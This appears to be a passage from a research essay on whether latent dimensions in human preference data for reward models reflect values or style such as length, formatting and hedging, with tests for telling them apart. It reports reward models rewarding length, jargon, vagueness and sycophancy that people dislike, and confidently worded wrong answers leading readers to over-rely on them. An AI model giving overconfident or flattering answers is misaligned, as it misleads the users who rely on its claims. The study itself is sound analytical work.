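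The researchers also created artificial personal preferences to test whether the method could find them. In one test, 60 simulated users judged the same responses according to different combinations of ten concepts. A user's own direction predicted about 40 percentage points more of their choices than another user's did. In a second test, they took PRISM's real embedding differences, removed the existing preference along one direction, and added an artificial one that pointed one way for half the users and the opposite way for the rest. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

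The planted preferences were very strong, however. The weakest reported for PRISM shifted each embedding difference along a single direction by half the typical length of such a difference. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, an ordinary difference has only about 1/64 of its length along a randomly chosen direction, so the planted signal was roughly 32 times as large. Real embeddings vary more along some directions than others, and a formatting preference may well lie along one with more variation. Even so, the test shows that the method can recover a conspicuous preference but gives little evidence about whether it can recover a faint one. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge this limit and do not claim that individual preferences are absent.

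### Why the two results differ

It is tempting to read these as contradictory findings about the same annotators. A few calculations suggest that they can both be right.

Even a large difference in taste has a small effect on how accurately a model predicts annotators' choices. If two responses differ only in format, by one standard deviation, a model fitted to the average annotator will always predict the list. The 18% of annotators who prefer paragraphs put an average weight of only about 0.23 on that preference, so they choose the paragraphs just 56% of the time. Modeling each annotator's taste would raise accuracy from 44% to 56% for this group, and by about two percentage points over all annotators. Most real pairs differ in other ways too, and many do not differ in format at all, so the practical gain would be smaller.

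A gain of one point would still have been visible on Community Alignment, where results varied by only 0.19 points between runs. The more important difference is probably how much each team tried to learn about a person. Movva and colleagues estimated one number for a feature they already knew was divisive. In their main configuration, Eldagla and colleagues estimated eight numbers per person and also had to learn which eight directions to use.

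Each extra number has a cost. If an analyst estimates k weights from n pairs without any penalty, estimation error worsens the log-likelihood on new pairs by about

k / (2n)

per pair. Replacing everyone's weight on a standardised feature with the average costs about τ²/8, so knowing each person's taste for paragraphs is worth 0.42²/8 = 0.022. The typical person in Eldagla and colleagues' sample had 225 pairs, of which about 135 went into training. Eight weights then cost 0.030, more than formatting is worth, while one weight costs 0.004. With 15 pairs, even a single weight would cost 0.033.

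Both teams reduced this problem by shrinking personal weights towards the average. Movva and colleagues could match the amount of shrinkage to the known spread for paragraphs and lists, whereas Eldagla and colleagues applied the same penalty in every direction. A penalty strong enough to suppress noise in seven directions may also suppress a real preference in the eighth. The teams also used different embeddings and measures. A better ranking of pairs can raise AUC without changing which response the model predicts, in which case accuracy stays the same.

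Sample size explains more on PRISM, where each person supplied about a tenth as much data. Chen and colleagues found that PRISM's participants differed stably in how much weight they gave several concrete features, most of all length. But participants had a median of six conversations each, too few to estimate their individual weights well. Personal information improved predictions of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of what everyone prefers. People can therefore have real differences in preference even when modeling those differences barely improves predictions.

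PRISM's 50-word limit may also have made length preferences harder to detect. The median response in Chen and colleagues' sample was only 57 words long, so someone who dislikes 400-word answers had little chance to show it.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found similar evidence in an experiment with real users. It brought back 530 of the original PRISM participants two years later to talk to four models without knowing which was which. One model was trained on everyone's PRISM ratings pooled together, and another also used a learned representation of each person. Participants preferred both to an ordinary chat model, but the personalized model had only a marginal advantage over the pooled one. Tastes may have changed in two years, so this probably understates how much fresh personal data could help. Still, the experiment makes it less likely that Eldagla and colleagues' result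 is peculiar to their method.

Where researchers in these studies could identify what annotators disagreed about, length and format were the largest sources of disagreement. Annotators also disagreed about content that touches on values, to a smaller but detectable degree. This does not show that people's values differ less than their tastes in formatting, because the prompts and responses gave annotators far more opportunity to disagree about taste.

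### When a difference in taste becomes an artifact

Calling the split over paragraphs and lists an "artifact" could suggest that it is unreal. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) offers terms that avoid this, separating four things a label can record. An annotator with a non-attitude has no preference and answers only because the task demands it. An annotator forms a constructed preference on the spot from whatever stands out, and it may change with the context. A measurement artifact comes from a failure in the measurement process. A genuine preference reflects the annotator's values or tastes.

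Under this scheme, a stable taste for paragraphs is a genuine preference, while someone who merely reacts to the most noticeable feature of each pair has a constructed one. A single label can't distinguish the two, but evidence from several occasions can. Movva and colleagues found that the weight they estimated from some conversations helped predict choices in others. Chen and colleagues found that participants who had asked for shorter answers in written feedback, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. These participants seem to have known what they wanted and chosen accordingly.

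People's preferences for flowing prose or checklists are real, but labeling them as a difference in values creates a false value dimension. An analyst would make this mistake with the most divisive direction in Community Alignment by reading a few flowing answers at one end and a few checklists at the other, then naming the direction "reflective versus practical values."

Checking a length or format dimension against demographic data might make it look more like a difference in values. Preference for prose or lists varies with age, education and gender, so an analyst could easily mistake it for a generational or class divide in outlook. A better check is to compare the dimension with what people say they care about. Chen and colleagues found that participants' relative priorities among the seven surveyed attributes, including values and safety, did not predict how much weight they gave to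 length. If the same is true of format, we can infer little about people's values from whether they prefer prose or lists.

Discarding the dimension as noise would be a different mistake. Subtracting each annotator's leaning towards prose as a bias would give a cleaner estimate of what they think about the content, but it would also remove the only record that nearly a fifth of annotators would rather read paragraphs.

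## Are hedging and confident tone matters of style or of values?

An editor can usually shorten a response or turn its paragraphs into a list without changing what it claims. Hedging is harder to classify because removing a hedge often changes the claim. "The bridge is safe" asserts more than "The bridge is probably safe", and the difference matters to a lorry driver deciding whether to cross.

### Three uses of a hedge

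Some hedges are filler. "I would say that Paris is perhaps best described as the capital of France" expresses no real doubt, so cutting the hedges loses nothing. Other hedges report uncertainty accurately. "This rash is probably eczema, but it could be ringworm" gives the reader a reason to have the rash checked. A writer can also hedge to avoid taking sides. For example, a writer who is asked whether abortion should be legal might set out the main arguments and add that the answer may depend on the reader's moral beliefs.

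Hedging is plainly a matter of style only when it is filler. An annotator who prefers a cautious answer about a rash may care about honesty, and one who prefers a balanced answer about abortion may believe that AI systems shouldn't push people towards a position.

Ghate and colleagues class confidence as a style dimension. This works for their synthetic pairs, where tone varies independently of stance. In ordinary preference pairs, the more confident response may also be more accurate, more one-sided, or the only one that answers the question.

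Counting hedging words cannot separate these cases. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a careful list of hedges, including "might", "perhaps", "probably" and "unclear", with rules to avoid counting "maybe" twice and to skip negated words. A count based on this list would still make no distinction between the hedges about Paris and those about the rash. It would also include no hedges from "Supporters stress the woman's rights, and opponents stress the life of the fetus", although that sentence takes no side.

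### Assertive answers and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether an assertive tone affects how well people spot factual errors. Five language models summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions, producing 1,500 responses in total. Some prompts included a hidden instruction to be cautious and uncertain, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", or to be authoritative and persuasive. Others asked for simple or complex language, and a baseline had no such instruction.

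One group of crowdworkers checked the responses for errors, a second rated their overall quality, and a third rated their assertiveness and complexity. The researchers also checked 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates. These are the shares of responses with a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Version | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
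| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported more errors in the cautious responses than in the assertive ones, while the researchers found the opposite. The crowdworkers reported errors at a little over half the researchers' rate for cautious responses and about a tenth of the researchers' rate for assertive ones.

The percentages seem to come from only 48 to 59 responses per version, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for sampling error to explain. Hosking and colleagues also acknowledge that their own ratings are not strictly unbiased.

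Crowdworkers were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. Few could have done so thoroughly, because their pay covered less than three minutes for a typical pair of responses, and they had to check each response for seven kinds of error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* warns that annotators under time pressure may rely on superficial features, and a confident tone is easy to notice.

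Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality at 0.68. This is weaker evidence that people like assertive wording, because the rating question asked how "assertive and persuasive" a response was. A rater could easily call a good answer persuasive because of its content. Hosking and colleagues say they cannot tell the direction of the relationship.

### Do annotators dislike expressed uncertainty?

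In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for hedges in four preference datasets, including WebGPT and HH-RLHF. One of the four is synthetic, so not all the labels are human. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen responses and 5.02% of rejected ones. By the calculation used earlier for bold text, hedged responses beat unhedged ones at most 47% of the time.

Annotators did not favour emphatic certainty either. Phrases such as "I'm certain" were slightly more common in rejected responses (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). Plain statements did best, so a linear latent dimension from hedged to emphatic would misrepresent these preferences, because it gives every increase in confidence the same effect.

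A reward model trained on the same datasets had a much stronger preference. Zhou and colleagues had it score the openings of possible answers to questions about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between plain and hedged openings would give the plain one a 99.7% chance of being preferred. The test used fragments such as "I think it's", which may have exaggerated the effect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a similar bias when reward models scored complete answers. The models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer included an expression of uncertainty.

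Zhou and colleagues conclude that human annotators are biased against uncertainty. The labels may instead reflect a preference for correct answers, because models tend to hedge when they are wrong. In the researchers' own tests of nine chat models on multiple-choice questions, 53% of emphatic answers were correct, compared with 32% of hedged ones. Suppose that annotators choose only for correctness and toss a coin when both responses are right or both are wrong. If the emphatic response is correct with probability a and the hedged one with probability h, independently, the hedged response wins with probability

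½ + (h − a)/2

The figures above give 39.5%. Annotators with no dislike of hedging could therefore reject hedged responses more often than the annotators in these datasets did, so the labels alone don't show a bias. Correctness probably explains less than this calculation allows, because the accuracy figures come from different models and questions, and Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that annotators often miss errors.

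### What hedges do for readers

Zhou and colleagues also tested how people respond to hedges. Participants played a trivia game about obscure capital cities in which they could rely on an AI agent's answer or look it up. Relying on a correct answer earned a point, and relying on a wrong one lost a point. Half the answers were wrong, so someone who relied on all of them would finish with zero.

When the agent hedged only its wrong answers, participants made the right decision 97% of the time. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants, which raises this figure, but few people could have done so well without using the hedges. In a separate test without feedback, people relied on plain statements about 90% of the time, as often as on emphatic ones. A developer who removes a hedge to make the style "neutral" therefore leaves most readers believing the answer is certain.

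The agent's confident mistakes also had lasting effects. In one version of the game, it gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Participants made the right decision in 76% of those rounds, and in only 86% of the later rounds, when the agent's wording was accurate again. When the agent instead hedged five correct answers, participants did worse at first (66%) but recovered to 98%. All participants were in the United States and read English. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) has since reported overreliance in other languages too.

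In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment that varied tone while keeping content much more constant than Hosking and colleagues could. Each of 800 people saw one AI explanation of a moral judgment about an image and a short scenario. Some explanations contained an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail. The researchers made the tone hedged, neutral or confident by changing words such as "might", "likely" and "definitely", and checked that this didn't affect length.

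A confident tone lowered the odds that a participant would report an error by a factor of e^(−0.49), or about 0.61. If half the readers would report an error in the neutral version, about 38% would do so in the confident one. However, 15.5% of participants reported errors in explanations that had none, and this estimate doesn't show whether the confident tone reduced correct reports more than false ones.

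Confidence made almost no difference to how much participants agreed with the judgment or trusted the system. This supports Hosking and colleagues' finding that people scrutinise confident text less, but not the idea that people like a response more because it sounds confident. But participants judged one explanation at a time, and tone could still matter when people choose between two.

Hedges can also help people recognise mistakes in a shared task. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) asked 210 people to judge moves in a puzzle from the messages that accompanied them. Participants accepted 78% of wrong moves when the messages were generic, 57% when they described the move, and 36% when they included hedges. Hedging also helped participants tell correct moves from wrong ones. When a model's measured uncertainty determined where the hedges went, participants accepted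 50% of wrong moves and did not show the same improvement, so the benefit depends on hedges appearing in the right places. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty increased trust, satisfaction and accuracy.

### Practical questions and contested ones

Preferences about hedging also depend on the question. Movva and colleagues estimated the following effects, in percentage points of win rate, for responses with the same word count:

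| Dataset | Feature of the response | Effect on win rate | Share of pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 | 23% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 | 12% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
| Community Alignment | Says the answer depends on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 | 12% |
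| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 | 22% |
| PRISM | Uses a neutral, formal tone and avoids partisan language | +9 | 10% |
| PRISM | Declines to express opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 | 12% |

People tend to prefer definitive answers on Reddit but dislike definitive opinions in PRISM, which covers more contested subjects. Someone who asks how to remove a stain wants to be told what to do, whereas equally firm wording in an answer about abortion tells the user what to believe. This difference suggests that people judge confident wording by its effect in context, so no single preference for confidence holds for both kinds of question.

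The comparison is not controlled. Reddit's labels come from upvotes on comments, and PRISM's come from ratings. Movva and colleagues' data excludes prompts with objectively correct answers, so the Reddit and HH-RLHF results mostly concern advice and everyday questions.

The results within PRISM are more informative because they come from the same group of people. These participants penalised definitive opinions, but they also penalised responses that expressed uncertainty instead of answering or declined to give an opinion. They apparently wanted a substantive answer that didn't press a view on them. However, a PRISM feature described as avoiding personal opinions and using a neutral, informational tone lowered the win rate by 8 points. Such short descriptions probably leave out whatever distinguishes these neutral responses from the kind participants seemed to want.

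As with length, opposite preferences can partly cancel out when an analyst pools all the questions. Suppose definitive wording raises the win rate by 8 points on practical questions and lowers it by 8 on contested ones. If 80% of the questions were practical, the average effect would be +4.8 points, and an analyst might report a mild preference for confidence even though people preferred less definitive wording on the other 20%.

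### Refusing is different from hedging

A hedged answer can still give users the information they asked for, but a refusal withholds it. Hosking and colleagues' instruction to be cautious raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so they left refusals out of their main comparison. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model instructed to be cautious replied that it didn't know much about it and explained how to make ordinary gin. Another gave no recipe and suggested consulting a licensed distiller. An annotator might have rejected either response because it lacked a sloe gin recipe, not because of its tone.

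In an earlier part of the same research, crowdworkers checked 900 responses for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered overall quality scores the most, and factual errors lowered them much less.

Researchers still often combine hedging with refusing to answer. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a scoring prompt for honesty that lists refusal alongside "I guess" and "probably" as signs of uncertainty. The HH-RLHF feature with the 14-point penalty combines uncertainty with deflection, so the penalty may come mainly from responses that never answered. Results from PKU-SafeRLHF, another dataset that Movva and colleagues examined, are consistent with this. Giving a definitive answer instead of hedging or refusing raised the win rate by 9 points, but using tentative language instead of direct statements also raised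 it by 3 points, a small effect that may be due to chance.

The requests being refused also vary. Movva and colleagues found that the strongest examples behind Chatbot Arena's 31-point penalty for refusals were appropriate refusals of toxic requests. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, engaging with violent or illegal requests lowered the win rate by 14 points. Oprea and Bâra nevertheless found that refusal did little to distinguish chosen from rejected responses in HH-RLHF. Both findings can hold if annotators liked refusals of harmful requests and disliked refusals of ordinary ones, and the two effects largely cancelled out.

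An analyst can separate refusal from hedging by keeping only pairs in which both responses answer the question. Movva and colleagues ran a similar check on another Chatbot Arena feature, the avoidance of sexual content. They removed the 8.8% of pairs in which either response explicitly refused, and the effect did not change. They do not report this check for cautious framing.

### When a confidence dimension may be called a value

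An analyst may reasonably call a confidence dimension a value if the preference remains when both responses answer the question, and if it depends on what the wording conveys. If the preference is the same wherever the hedge appears, it is a matter of style. Annotators who value honesty should prefer hedges on doubtful claims and plain statements on well-supported ones. Those who value neutrality should prefer balanced answers on contested questions, even over one-sided answers they agree with.

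For honesty, the analyst can write this as a regression:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + δzu + γℓ)

Here z measures how much more A hedges than B, u is 1 if the evidence leaves the answer in doubt and 0 if it doesn't, and ℓ is the difference in word count. An annotator who dislikes hedging everywhere has a negative β and a δ of zero. One who wants accurate reports of uncertainty has a negative β but a positive β + δ, because they penalise hedges on settled questions and reward them on doubtful ones. Someone has to judge u independently of the wording, and this takes most of the effort.

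Asking annotators whether they value honesty is useful but cannot replace this test. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that people can share a value and still interpret a word like "honest" differently. One annotator might see "I'm not sure" as candid and another as evasive.

Applied to the human results above, the rule gives these names:

| Result | Does it meet the rule? | Justified name |
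|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues: assertive responses rated higher | No. The instructions set the tone regardless of what the model knew | Assertive wording |
| Zhou and colleagues: hedges more common in rejected responses | Unknown. The counts do not show which hedges were accurate | Hedging |
| HH-RLHF: penalty for uncertainty or deflection | No. Some responses did not answer | Answering directly |
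| Reddit: advantage for definitive answers | Unknown. Nobody checked whether the confidence was justified | Definitive answers |
| Chatbot Arena: penalty for refusal | No. One response withheld what the user asked for | Refusal |
| PRISM: penalty for definitive opinions, advantage for a neutral tone | Partly. The preference suits contested questions | Even-handedness, provisionally |

Under the rule, confidence also remains a style feature in Eldagla and colleagues' analysis of Community Alignment. It was the concept most closely aligned with the shared preference direction, but this doesn't show whether annotators preferred confidence only when it was justified.

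PRISM's result comes closest to showing a value, but participants may instead have disliked opinions that conflicted with their own. Suppose a response with a definitive opinion wins 60% of the time when the participant shares the opinion and 32% when they don't, and the two cases are equally common. It then wins 46% of the time overall, which matches the 8-point penalty even though these participants don't value neutrality. To rule this out, an analyst would need to know each participant's view on the question and check whether they still chose the balanced response over one that agreed with them.

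## How can a dimension be tested for style before it is named?

An analyst who suspects that a latent dimension follows length, formatting or tone can test this before naming it. The tests below run roughly from least to most resource-intensive. They use each response's score on the dimension, u · φ(x, y), and the difference in score within each pair, s = u · z.

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
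|---|---|---|
| Predict choices from length or style alone | Style predicts choices as well as the dimension does | Style features that nobody counted |
| Correlate scores with style counts, then repeat on pairs of equal length | The dimension rises and falls with a style feature | Whether style or accompanying content moves the score |
| Score rewrites that change one feature | The feature itself moves the score | Whether people care about that feature |
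| Shuffle labels, plant a known signal and refit | Faulty code, unstable directions, dimensions unrelated to choice | A real and stable preference about style |
| Compare annotators' positions across styles and with survey answers | A supposed value that changes with the style of the responses | Values that everyone shares or that the survey left out |

### Length and style as rival predictors

An analyst can start by comparing the dimension's accuracy with that of predictors that use only style. One such predictor always picks the longer response. Another is a regression on a few style counts, fitted to the same choices and tested on the same held-out pairs as the dimension. If the dimension predicts 62% of choices and the style regression predicts 61%, there is not yet evidence that the dimension contains more than style.

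Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, ran such a test on a benchmark for reward models. Each of its 2,830 response pairs belongs to one user, whose own criteria define a good answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the chosen response to meet those criteria and the rejected one to avoid them, so the labels come from the design rather than from people's choices. To check whether the chosen and rejected responses also differed in style, the researchers trained two classifiers. One used only the frequency of each of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of". The other used the number of tokens and sentences, average sentence length, vocabulary variety and punctuation density.

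The classifiers were right between 61% and 65% of the time, depending on the subject. Ma and colleagues conclude that style cannot reliably separate the responses, but many reward models did no better. On arts and entertainment, the function-word classifier scored 65.0%, and 9 of the 17 general-purpose reward models and AI judges scored lower. The comparison favours the classifier, which had trained on other pairs from the benchmark, and its test set for this subject had only about 150 pairs. However, the classifier may also be better than it looks. If it judged each response separately, and the scores are normally distributed and independent, its accuracy at picking the right response from a pair would be

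Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(0.65)) ≈ 71%

That would put it ahead of every model except Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 72.4%.

The researchers also had a language model paraphrase every response. The accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, so the models were probably not relying on particular phrases. But a paraphrase can change vocabulary and sentence structure while leaving length, layout and confidence mostly unchanged.

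Equal accuracy does not prove that a dimension is stylistic, since the dimension and the style predictor may be right about different pairs. A regression that includes both can settle this:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βs + γ · f)

Here f lists the differences in style counts. If adding s does not improve predictions on held-out pairs, the choices give no reason to name the dimension after a value. Even if it does, the improvement could come from a style feature missing from f. For example, neither of Ma and colleagues' classifiers counted bullet points or headings, and formatting had the largest effect in Community Alignment.

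### Correlations, and pairs of equal length

The next test measures how closely the scores track features of style, whether or not they predict choices. For each pair, the analyst counts the differences in words, bullet points, headings and hedges, and correlates each one with s. A correlation of 0.9 with word count would make it very hard to defend naming the dimension after a value. A correlation of 0.3 could arise because responses that express more of a value also tend to be longer. A scatter plot can also help, because a dimension whose scores peak at around 200 words may show no linear correlation with length.

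The analyst then repeats the analysis on pairs of responses that are almost equally long. Accuracy on these pairs can be badly misleading. In the earlier example with length and a single value, annotators chose only on the value, but the first principal component was almost pure length and predicted 61% of choices. When both responses are exactly the same length, the length part of the component's score is zero and only the small value part remains, so the component predicts 100% of choices. An analyst who looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that the dimension was a value.

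The spread of the scores shows that the component mostly measures length. Their standard deviation is 3.0 across all pairs but only 0.1 across pairs matched for length. An analyst should therefore report how much of the spread remains after matching, as well as the accuracy.

Matching responses on length does not control for bold text or a confident tone. It can also leave an unrepresentative set of pairs. If bulleted responses are nearly always longer than responses in paragraphs, the few matched pairs that differ in layout will contain unusually short lists or long paragraphs.

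### Rewriting a response to change one feature

The analyst needs counterfactual rewrites to find out whether a feature itself changes the score. For example, the analyst instructs a language model to make a response longer while keeping everything else the same, then scores both versions.

*DynaCF* (2026) measures how sensitive reward models are to style by neutralising the formatting, verbosity or tone of the chosen response and leaving the rejected one unchanged. If m is the chosen response's lead before the change and m′ is its lead afterwards, the size of the change is |m − m′|, and the preference counts as flipped if m′ is below zero. The same calculation works for a latent dimension, with s in place of m. An analyst should count flips only where m was above zero, since a response that was already behind has not flipped.

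A language model asked to change one attribute of a response usually changes others too. Suppose a confident response with several typos scores 1.0 on some dimension, and hedging alone would lower the score by 0.2. The model hedges the response but also corrects the typos, which raises the score by 0.5. The rewritten response scores 1.3, so the effect of confidence appears to be 1.0 − 1.3 = −0.3, when it is really +0.2.

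Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) deal with this in *RATE* by rewriting twice. The rewriter turns the hedged version back into a confident one, which scores 1.5 because the typos are still gone. The analyst then compares the two rewrites, leaving out the original, and gets the correct effect, 1.5 − 1.3 = 0.2. Both versions have been through the rewriter, so its unintended changes largely cancel out.

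Let Re(y, 1) be a rewrite of response y that has the feature, Re(y, 0) a rewrite that lacks it, and R the score. For a response that starts with the feature, the estimate is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

and for a response that starts without it,

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The analyst averages the effect of adding a style feature over many responses, and separately averages the effect of removing it. The two averages can differ because adding bullet points to a paragraph may not have the opposite effect to removing them from a list.

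Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased under two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add to the score separately from the feature under study. GPT-4o meets the first assumption for typos, which it nearly always corrects. That assumption is harder to meet when the feature is length, because a rewriter has to invent material to lengthen a response and choose what to drop to shorten it. The longer version may therefore also contain more information or more mistakes.

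One check is to rewrite each response twice, first changing a feature and then changing it back, and compare the scores with those of the originals. If the rewriter changed only that feature, the two sets of scores would have the same distribution. When Reber and colleagues did this for sentiment in HH-RLHF responses, the distribution shifted, so a single rewrite would have given a biased estimate. Another check is to grade the rewrites. *RewardExplainer* (2026) has two language models rate rewrites of 50 response pairs from 1 to 10, with high marks for changing the target feature and leaving the rest alone. One of the models also wrote the rewrites, so its ratings need to be checked against the other's.

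A dimension can pass a rewrite test and still barely predict which responses people prefer. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a score for how closely a response matches the intent of its prompt. The score favoured human-chosen responses over stylistic rewrites of those same responses 87.7% of the time, but it did little better than chance at telling chosen responses from rejected ones.

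### Five features tested on models and people

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) add the missing human comparison in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They studied five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, rewrite each answer to have more of the feature, and rewrite it again to have less. Four reward models scored the two rewrites, and three people compared them without seeing the scores.

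The researchers calculate two figures for each feature. Skew is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is how often the model and the majority of people disagree:

Miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |Mᵢ − Hᵢ|

For pair i, Mᵢ is 1 if the model prefers the version with more of the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and Hᵢ records the human majority in the same way.

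| Feature | Skew of reward models | Skew of people | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | 12.6% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 26–44% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly below people's | About 50% | 40.6% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Well below the models' | Over 50% |

The range for length follows from the two skews and the average miscalibration of 39.4% across the five features. People and reward models both clearly preferred structured answers, but people usually preferred the shorter version while the models usually preferred the longer one. A test without people would have shown that the models favoured both structure and length, but not that only their preference for length departed from human taste.

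Miscalibration is easier to interpret next to what chance would produce. If a model and a group of people choose independently, with skews m and h, they disagree at a rate of

m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)

If the models' choices were unrelated to people's, the two would disagree about 19% of the time on structure. Much of their good agreement on structure therefore comes from both nearly always picking the list. On jargon, unrelated choices would disagree about 49% of the time. The models' actual disagreement was slightly higher, so their choices about jargon were no closer to people's than chance.

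The human majorities are uncertain. Bharadwaj and colleagues report 71.9% agreement on length, on a scale that gives a pair 1 if all three people agree and ⅔ if two do. The lowest possible figure is therefore 66.7%, and 71.9% means that all three agreed on only about one pair in six. Agreement on vagueness was higher, at 85.7%, but the researchers labelled those pairs themselves because the questions required expertise.

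Some rewrites also changed more than one feature. In the paper's example of vagueness, the specific answer is in paragraphs, while the vague one is a series of short items with headings. Reward models that favour structure could prefer the vague answer without favouring vagueness. The appendix's instruction for removing structure is a copy of the one for removing flattery. This is probably a copying error, but if the researchers used that instruction, both versions in the structure test may have contained lists.

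Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the models' preferences in 2,500 pairs from the training data shared by all four reward models. When only one response in a pair was structured, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. The researchers treat these labels as human, although the collection also includes synthetic pairs. On the rewritten pairs, the average correlation between a feature and preference was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model, so the models tended to reward features that people mildly disliked. This fits the researchers' view that reward models exaggerate small imbalances in training data, but it doesn't establish the cause, because they did not train a model on balanced data from the start.

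Their proposed fix is to train the reward models further on pairs in which the rejected response has been rewritten to have more of the feature. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Nearly all of the improvement came from jargon and vagueness, and the 3.4-point fall for length was well within the margin of error. The models had already matched people on structure, so the human comparison gave no reason to correct it. The extra training lowered skew on structure by 10 points, and miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, though that rise could also be due to chance.

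### Shuffled labels, planted signals and repeated fits

Other tests check the method that produced the dimension. The simplest is to replace the preference labels with ones chosen by coin toss and rerun the analysis. If the leading dimension looks the same afterwards, it cannot have come from people's choices. Uncentred principal components never change under this test, because they do not depend on the labels.

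When Eldagla and colleagues shuffled the labels, the resulting direction matched none of their 11 concepts better than chance. Its accuracy of about 50% on held-out pairs showed that it had learned nothing. The size of its weights would not have shown this, because it was almost the same as the original direction's (1.124 overall on Community Alignment, compared with 1.136).

An analyst can also plant a signal by generating labels from a known rule and checking whether the method recovers it. Eldagla and colleagues planted a preference for fluency and recovered a direction with a cosine of 0.98 to the planted one in PRISM and 0.996 in Community Alignment. To test for style artifacts, an analyst could keep the real responses and make every label depend on a value. If the method still ranks length first, its top dimension is weak evidence of why people chose as they did.

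The analyst should also refit the model from different random starting points and on different splits of the data. After 1,500 training steps, Eldagla and colleagues had ten versions of the shared direction with cosines between 0.68 and 0.97, which looked like several distinct solutions. After 10,000 steps, the cosines were all above 0.999. Accuracy had risen only from 67.96% to 68.14%, so it was almost no help in detecting that the earlier directions had not converged. With different splits, the cosine was 0.86, so the direction still depended somewhat on the training pairs.

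None of these checks can separate style from values, because a real preference for bullet points disappears when the labels are shuffled and reappears with every random seed, just as a moral preference would.

### How the controls apply to LoRe's formatting fault

LoRe's released code put brackets and quotation marks around every rejected response, which inflated accuracy from about 0.59 to 0.98. This fault shows that it matters where in the process an analyst applies a control. Eldagla and colleagues also found that 151 of the 12,999 conversation turns had no rejected response, and that the original code had embedded an empty pair of brackets instead.

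LoRe can penalise basis rewards that stray from the pretrained reward direction, but a separate error in the code gave it the wrong direction. The code loaded the reward model without its scoring head and used a column from an internal layer instead.

Shuffling the labels would have exposed the bracket fault only if the analyst had shuffled them in the raw data. The code would then have put brackets around whichever response was newly marked as rejected, and accuracy would have stayed near 0.98 even though the labels were meaningless. If the analyst had shuffled after the embedding step, the brackets would no longer have matched the labels, accuracy would have fallen to about 0.50, and the method would have appeared to pass.

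Changing the seed would probably have given false reassurance too, because the same obvious mark was present in every run. Style counts would have revealed the fault only if the analyst took them from the text that the embedding model received, rather than from the original responses. A simpler check is to pass one response through the code twice, once as chosen and once as rejected, and confirm that the two embeddings are identical.

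### Why a concept label is weak evidence

After these checks, an analyst may still want to name the dimension by comparing it with concept vectors, as Eldagla and colleagues did for confidence, formatting and nine other concepts. But each vector depends partly on which language model wrote the contrasting texts used to build it.

The researchers generated pairs for six concepts twice, using the same prompts but a different model each time. They also split each model's pairs in half to see how much a vector varied by chance.

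| Concept | Cosine between the two models' vectors | Cosine between halves from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.95 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Formatting | 0.93 | 0.98–0.99 |
| Diversity | 0.83 | 0.96–0.99 |
| Fluency | 0.78 | 0.94–0.97 |
| Confidence | 0.76 | 0.95–0.97 |
| Repetition | −0.25 | 0.85–0.95 |

The mean cosine between models was 0.667, or 0.85 excluding repetition, so most concepts were roughly reproducible. The two vectors for repetition pointed in opposite directions, so a dimension that matched one model's "repetition" would tend to match the other's "lack of repetition". Both sets of text looked correct when the researchers read them. One model may have made its repetitive texts longer and the other made them shorter, but the paper does not identify the cause.

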